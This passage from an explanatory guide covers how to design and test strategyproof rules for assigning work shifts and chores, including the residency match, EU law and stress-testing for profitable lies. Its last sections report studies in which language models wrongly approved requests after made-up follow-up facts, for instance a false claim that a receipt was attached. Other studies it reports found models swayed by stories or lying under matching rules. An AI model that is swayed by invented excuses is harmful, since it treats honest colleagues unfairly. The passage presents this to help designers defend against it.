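Penalties also can't create enough reviewers. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* reports 17,087 submissions and 10,636 reviewers, or about 1.6 papers per reviewer, compared with 1.2 in January. One option the organisers discussed was to give more reviewing to authors with several submissions. Such a rule would base part of each person's workload on their submission count, which is in the conference's own records and so is much harder to misreport than how busy they are.

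## Explaining and testing the system

Lying can't help anyone under a strategyproof rule, but people who haven't heard of the proof or don't believe it may still lie. This can leave both them and their colleagues with worse tasks.

### People lie even when it can't help

The most detailed evidence comes from medicine. New doctors in the United States rank the hospital training programmes, or residencies, that they want to join, and the programmes rank the applicants. The National Resident Matching Program (NRMP) then uses a procedure called *deferred acceptance*:

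1. Each applicant applies to the programme at the top of their list.
2. Each programme keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to its number of places, and rejects the others.
3. Rejected applicants apply to the next programme on their lists. A programme can drop someone it kept earlier to make room for an applicant it prefers.
4. When nobody has any applications left to make, the matches become final.

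Applicants lose nothing by listing an unlikely favourite first. If their favourite rejects them, they compete for their second choice on equal terms with people who listed that choice first.

Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, tested whether applicants act on this. They recruited 1,714 medical students who had just submitted their real lists and had them play a simplified match with five imaginary programmes, which paid gift cards worth $50, $25, $15, $10 and $7.50. They told the students that the standard NRMP procedure would decide placements. Listing the programmes in order of value was always the best strategy, but 23.3% of the students did something else. Most of them changed the order, and others left programmes out.

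These students earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for the honest ones. Lying doesn't account for the whole gap. The researchers had given each student a random test score, and students with low scores both lied more often and had worse chances of a good match.

Distrust of the organisers can't explain much of the lying, since 97.3% of students trusted the NRMP to run the procedure honestly. Confusion seems a more likely explanation. Students who had taken advice from the NRMP's website were 12 percentage points more likely to be honest, while advice from other students made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for other factors. Careful students may be more likely to read the website, so this doesn't prove that the advice worked.

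The same confusion probably affects real lists. Students who admitted misreporting to the NRMP were also more likely to misreport in the experiment (33.0%, compared with 22.6% of the others). *A conditional match rate anomaly and ranking pressure in residency matching programs* (2025) cites a 2012 survey of medical schools in which 16% of respondents' lists departed from their true preferences for reasons other than simple error.

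Nurses and support staff would probably get less training in their rota software than these students got in the match. Women in the experiment were also eight percentage points more likely than men to misreport, so a rule that rewards honesty can still be unfair to a group that understands it less well.

### Making honesty obvious

The menu of trades for Michigan's investigators is *obviously strategyproof*, because whenever an investigator has to choose, the worst result of honesty is at least as good as the best result of any lie. The economist Shengwu Li introduced this test in 2017 to explain why people find some strategyproof rules easier than others.

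Choosing in order can pass or fail depending on how the software runs it. Suppose Ana and two colleagues take one chore each, in a random order. The software could ask each person to choose when their turn comes, or it could collect everyone's rankings in advance and choose for them. Here is what happens if Ana considers pretending that she minds the cleaning (30) less than the minutes (20):

| | Worst result of honesty | Best result of the lie |
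|---|---|---|
| Ana picks in person, with all three chores left | 20 | 30 |
| Ana submits a ranking in advance | 50 | 20 |

When she picks in person, she can see that taking the cleaning would be a mistake. If she submits a ranking instead, she might be honest and still end up with the on-call shift, or lie and end up with the minutes because someone else had already taken the cleaning. To see that lying can't help, she has to work through every possible picking order and every set of choices her colleagues could make.

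If everyone is honest, submitting rankings in advance and picking in turn lead to the same division of chores. In Li's laboratory experiment, groups of four divided money prizes using each method. About 36% of rounds ended differently from how they would have with honest players when people submitted rankings in advance, compared with about 7% when they picked in turn.

A designer can therefore improve honesty without changing the rule by letting people pick in person, but this takes longer. If 40 nurses on a ward choose one after another and each gets half a day, the roster takes 20 days. Short appointments would help, and the ward could use a ranking as a backup for anyone who misses theirs.

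Auctions offer a similar choice. In the second-price auction for the on-call shift, Ana's honest bid of €50 could leave her with nothing, while a false bid of €60 could win her €100 if Ben asked for that much. An honest bid would have won the same €100, but she has to work that out. The software could instead start the pay at €100 and lower it until Ana or Ben drops out, then give the shift to the other person at that price. While the pay is above €50, Ana gets nothing by dropping out and can't end up worse off by staying, as long as she drops out at €50. Below €50, staying can only lose her money. *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2025) proves that a broad class of auctions with rising prices is obviously strategyproof, and the auction with falling pay is the equivalent for chores.

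Some rules have no obviously strategy-proof version. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski prove in *Stable Matching Mechanisms are Not Obviously Strategy-Proof* (2015) that this is true of the residency match, at least if it must never leave an applicant and a programme who would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. For such rules, a simple fact can be more persuasive than a proof that the rule can't be gamed. For the nomination rule, a table could show staff how much nominating a chore lowers their chance of getting it.

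### Software or discussion

People can also understand a rule and still think its results are unfair. In their second experiment, Lee and Baykal had 103 people divide real chores, such as washing dishes, mopping a floor and sorting rubbish, and then do them. Sixteen groups used Spliddit, and 17 had up to ten minutes to discuss how to divide the chores. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the fairness of their own share at 4.76 on average after using Spliddit and at 6 after a discussion.

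Interviews suggest why. In the discussion groups, 14 of the 53 participants gave something up for the others, which Spliddit's form cannot record. Fourteen participants also assumed that colleagues who had agreed to their chores were content.

Discussion may seem fairest to people who are good at it. Participants who considered themselves influential in groups rated the overall fairness of the two methods' results very differently, while less influential participants rated them about equally. One participant who took the lead described being "able to get my pick of tasks". In the earlier experiment, about a quarter of participants valued Spliddit because it let them avoid an awkward conversation.

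The groups were mostly strangers who met once, and Lee and Baykal measured how fair people found the results, not whether they had been honest. Colleagues who argue about the same rota every month may come to prefer the software.

Lee and Baykal suggest using the software's result as a starting point for discussion. This would give people more say, but it could also undo the guarantee against gaming. If Ana chooses first and knows that people can renegotiate afterwards, she might take a chore that Ben badly wants and demand something in exchange for it. It is safer to let the team discuss the rule, including the quotas and the weight of each task, before anyone reports preferences or learns their place in the order.

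The designer should also ask staff whether a roster feels fair, instead of asking a language model to guess. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about shares of an imaginary treasure that 150 people had also answered. The main models tested gave the same answer as the matching person only 55–67% of the time, even though each question had only two possible answers.

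### Does explaining the rule help people cheat?

Explaining a rule helps people game it if the rule is safe only because they don't understand it. Sailors who knew when the US Navy would review its maximum payment could hold out for more, and the trial run at Harvard Business School helped students game the course draft.

When honesty is the best choice, explaining the system doesn't help anyone gain by lying, and it may stop people from lying because they wrongly think it will help them. Secrecy also tends not to last. Ana needed only one week's roster to work out how to exploit the lowest-report rule.

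The team should know the rule, the quotas, the task weights and how often the employer checks excuses. But the software should keep individual reports private, because a liar can use them to beat a colleague by a point, and colluding team members can use them to enforce a pact. The employer also shouldn't reveal which excuses it will check.

People also need a way to check a lottery, since they can't tell from one bad draw whether it was fair. The employer could announce in advance that it will base the draw on the winning numbers of a national lottery held after reports close. Anyone could then rerun the program with those numbers and get the same result.

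### What EU law requires

Some employers in Europe can no longer keep the rule secret. The EU's Platform Work Directive covers companies that organise work through apps, such as food delivery and taxi services. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists workers' rights to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions. The directive requires this information to include the main factors in the software's decisions and their relative importance. A scoring system that works only while workers don't know what counts would be hard to run under these rules.

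Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four of the 27 met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). They were Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Simet and Bacciarelli reported the day before the deadline that about half of the countries without a law were debating one (2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Workers in the late countries generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so for now their rights depend on existing national law.

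The EU's AI Act applies to hospitals and offices as well as platforms. It classes AI systems as high-risk if their purpose is to allocate tasks based on people's individual behaviour or personal traits. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system, and people can ask for an explanation of its role in decisions that significantly affect them. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so employers should check which date now applies.

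A plain rotation probably falls outside these high-risk rules because it ignores behaviour and traits. A program that only follows fixed instructions also may not count as AI. Software that infers who is good at difficult cases is much more likely to be covered. It is less clear whether a stated dislike of night shifts counts as a personal trait.

### Searching for profitable lies

Before launch, the designer should try to cheat the system. Even if the rule has been proven to resist gaming, the program may contain a mistake or use an input that the proof leaves out.

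1. **Simulate honest reports.** Create teams with known burdens, based on old rosters or made-up numbers. Include teams whose members dread the same shifts and teams with varied tastes. Run the software and record each person's true burden and the total.
2. **Search for each person's most profitable lie.** Keep everyone else honest and try different reports for one person at a time, including false availability and padded hours. Always score the results by that person's true burdens.
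3. **Repeat with several liars.** Let two or more people lie at once, both separately and as partners who want to lower their combined burden.
4. **Record three figures.** These are the largest gain for a liar, the largest loss for a colleague and the efficiency loss.

Here is the result for Ana and Ben's original chores, when each chore goes to whoever reports the lower number and each person's numbers have to add up to 100:

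| | Ana's burden | Ben's burden | Liar's gain | Colleague's loss | Efficiency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 50 | 40 | – | – | 0 |
| Ana reports 41, 36, 23 | 20 | 75 | 30 | 35 | 5 |
| Ben reports 51, 31, 18 | 80 | 25 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Both of these lies at once | 50 | 60 | none | – | 20 |

Ben's best lie gains him half as much as Ana's gains her, but lowers the team's total by three times as much. If both tell the lie that would have worked against an honest colleague, Ana gains nothing, Ben ends up 20 points worse off, and the team's total is as low as it can be. A lottery's average total is 100, which is better than this rule's whenever Ben lies, but not when only Ana does. A designer who tested only one liar could easily choose wrongly between the rule and the lottery.

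With three chores and whole numbers, each person has 5,151 possible reports, so a computer can try them all. With ten chores there are more than four trillion, so the search has to start from plausible lies, such as exaggerating the worst chore or copying a colleague's numbers, and improve them step by step. Even if this search finds nothing, a lie that benefits the person telling it may still exist. The designer can test the search on a rule with a known flaw, such as Kajibuntan's, where it should find a lie at least as good as Mika's. Under a plain rotation, no lie about preferences should help, so if the search finds one that does, the program has a bug.

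Rules that use chance need more careful testing. If a person's burden varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 20 points, the estimated gain from lying could be off by half a point even with 10,000 draws each for the honest report and the lie. A search that compares thousands of lies will also pick out some that appear to help only by chance, so the designer should retest the best one with new draws.

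The searches in the table assume that the liar knows everyone else's report. This gives the worst case, which is also what the incentive ratio measures. A second search should limit the liar to what a colleague would know, such as last month's roster, and look for the lie that works best on average. If a lie gains 30 points with perfect information but usually backfires without it, the designer may accept the risk, as long as team members can't gradually learn the missing information from the roster.

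Staffing levels matter too. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (2026) similarly measures efficiency loss by comparing an ideal rule's results when people report honestly and when they report strategically. The loss was highest when the resources it studies were moderately scarce. When there is plenty for everyone, people get what they ask for and have little reason to lie. A designer should therefore test an ordinary week, a well-staffed week and a week with several people on leave.

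Language models could play team members who lie about their preferences in tests of the system. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) gave models full information about preferences and places. They often lied to their own advantage under the "Boston" rule, which fills places with people who ranked them first before it considers anyone else. Under a more complicated rule that people can also manipulate, their lies often left them worse off. So these models might help show which lies ordinary colleagues would try, but an exhaustive search is better for finding the most damaging one.

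### What to watch for after launch

Real people may find lies that the tests missed. Three patterns in the data are worth watching, though all of them can be innocent:

| Pattern | Possible gaming | Possible innocent causes |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailability that clusters on unpopular slots | Inventing commitments to avoid the worst shifts | Childcare, religious observance, a second job, no night buses |
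| Identical bids | A pact, or a successful lie that people have shared | Similar lives, shared training, answers the form filled in by default |
| Sudden changes in stated costs | Learning from the last roster what pays | A new baby, an injury, a house move, a change to the form |

Some of these patterns will also appear by chance. Suppose 40 nurses each block out four days at random in every four-week roster. In any one roster, each nurse has about a 0.3% chance of blocking out only weekend days. Over the 13 rosters in a year, this would happen nearly twice on average across the ward.

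It is therefore better to look at the whole team before looking at individuals. If weekend absences rise across the ward soon after the new software arrives, the rule is probably rewarding them, and make-up duty may solve the problem without anyone investigating a colleague. A manager can also ask staff for their preferences in an anonymous survey that has no effect on the roster, then compare the answers with the preferences the team enters in the software. Budish and Cantillon used a similar comparison to detect lying in the Harvard draft.

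A pattern in one person's data justifies asking them about it but doesn't justify a penalty. Even software built to find collusion rings wrongly flagged many honest reviewers. People with illnesses or caring duties are especially likely to have unusual patterns of absence, and the Deliveroo ruling shows the legal risk of automatically penalising them.

### When a language model reads the requests

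Many people would rather write "I'd struggle with Friday because my back is bad" than give Friday a numerical score. A language model can read such a message, but if it also decides who works on Friday, proofs about rotations or menus don't apply to it. The designer has to test whether people can avoid work by writing a persuasive excuse.

The published evidence on this is limited. Most of the relevant experiments from 2025 and 2026 concern money, goods or customers' claims rather than staff who might lie to avoid a chore.

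*The Follow-Up Effect* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of false excuses. Models approved or denied customers' requests by applying written criteria to verified records. In 130 of the requests, one required item was missing, so the models should have denied them. Emotional appeals, insults and arguments without new facts raised the rate of wrong approvals by at most 3.1 percentage points. But a made-up fact that supplied the missing item raised it by 5.7 to 22.1 points when the models weren't using step-by-step reasoning.

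The same false statement usually worked better when sent as a separate message than as part of the original request. In one example, Claude Haiku 5.5 denied an insurance claim for lack of a receipt, then approved it when the customer wrote back, falsely, that a receipt was attached. One frontier model, GPT-6.1-Sol, never approved these requests. Telling the model that everything the customer writes is unverified kept wrong approvals after a denial to 5.2% or less in three of the four other model families.

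A nurse could try the same thing by answering a refusal with a new detail about a sick child. Checking that detail would be harder for the ward's model than for the insurer's, because a ward often has no verified record to compare with the nurse's message.

The stories people tell also affect how models divide resources. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) had 14 models split $10,000 among people asking for help with rent, medical bills or education. On average, people whose problems had an outside cause, such as a layoff, got $469 more than people who had made a risky choice, such as leaving a job. People with a stigmatised problem, such as heavy drinking, got $795 more if they said they were dealing with it. Lukk didn't test lying, but anyone can add a sentence like that to a request.

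The weight given to a stated dislike can also depend on the model. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work in human-AI task*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) asked people and 21 models to assign tasks to either a human or an AI worker. People needed about 3.5 points of expected enjoyment to make up for one point of accuracy. For eight models, the figure was significantly higher, ranging from about 4 to 25 points. If an employer switched models, the same complaint could count for much less, even with the same instructions.

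*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models dividing goods put efficiency ahead of fairness unless instructed to be fair. A model that allocated chores this way would tend to give each one to whoever seemed to mind it least, the rule that rewarded Ana for exaggerating.

### Let the model fill in a form

In a safer design, the model turns each message into a structured report and a fixed rule makes the assignment. *LLM-Enhanced, Data-Driven Personalized and Equitable Clinician Scheduling* (Jha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for a pain clinic. A small language model reads notes such as "Conference" or "Vacation" and labels the clinician as available or unavailable that day. An optimiser then assigns the shifts. The tests used synthetic schedules and notes, so the results don't show how real clinicians would behave.

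Their system accepts every note of unavailability as true, so a false note works as well as a true one. But any note has the same effect as ticking a box, so writing a moving story has no advantage over writing "unavailable".

| | The model decides | The model fills in a form |
|---|---|---|
| What a good story can change | Potentially the whole assignment | Only the fields on the form |
| Does a proof about the rule apply? | No | Yes, for the fields the proof covers |
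| What the designer has to test | Every kind of message, many times | Whether the form matches the message |
| Main remaining risk | Persuasive or invented excuses | False claims of unavailability |

If the rule is strategyproof about preferences, Ana can't get a better result from a false form than from a true one, so clever wording can help her only if the model would otherwise have misread her message. The software can deal with misreadings by showing her the completed form and letting her correct it before the deadline. It should also process each message separately, so that Ana can't change Ben's form by writing that he is happy to work nights.

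Some excuses should change the outcome. The form can record that Ana has given a medical reason and send it to a person who can check it, so that the model doesn't have to judge whether she is telling the truth.

This design may also have a legal advantage. The AI Act exempts some systems from its high-risk rules if they only perform a narrow procedural task, and it gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example. The exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people, so the system could lose it if its form includes a field for "reliability".

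Either design needs a test with pairs of messages. The designer can take an ordinary request from Ana to skip a Friday night shift and write several versions:

- a plain request with no reason
- the same request with an excuse that nobody can check
- the same excuse, told more movingly
- the same excuse, sent only after a refusal
- the plain request with "strongly prefer" in place of "prefer".

The software handles a team member's message many times with an excuse and many times without it, while everyone else's messages stay the same. Suppose a team of five has one shift to fill, and Ana's chance of getting it falls from 20% to 5% when she adds the excuse. If the shift is a burden of 50 points to her, the excuse reduces her expected burden by 7.5 points and raises each colleague's chance of getting the shift to 23.75%. About 200 runs of each version would be enough to tell a difference this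 large from luck.

The designer should then attribute the same excuse to each of the other team members, in case the model believes some people more than others. These tests should look like ordinary requests. In Lukk's experiment, nearly all the models split the money equally when the requests were identical except for names that suggested different races. The average gap between racial groups grew from $36 to $121 when the stories varied as well.

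If the model only fills in a form, the plain request and all three versions with the excuse should lead to the same preferences on the form, and only the field for reasons should differ. The "strongly prefer" version may differ if the form records how much someone minds a shift, as in the rosters that Goel and colleagues tested. In that case, the designer has to include the choice of adverb when searching for profitable lies. An update to the model can change any of these results, so the employer should repeat the tests before using each new version.
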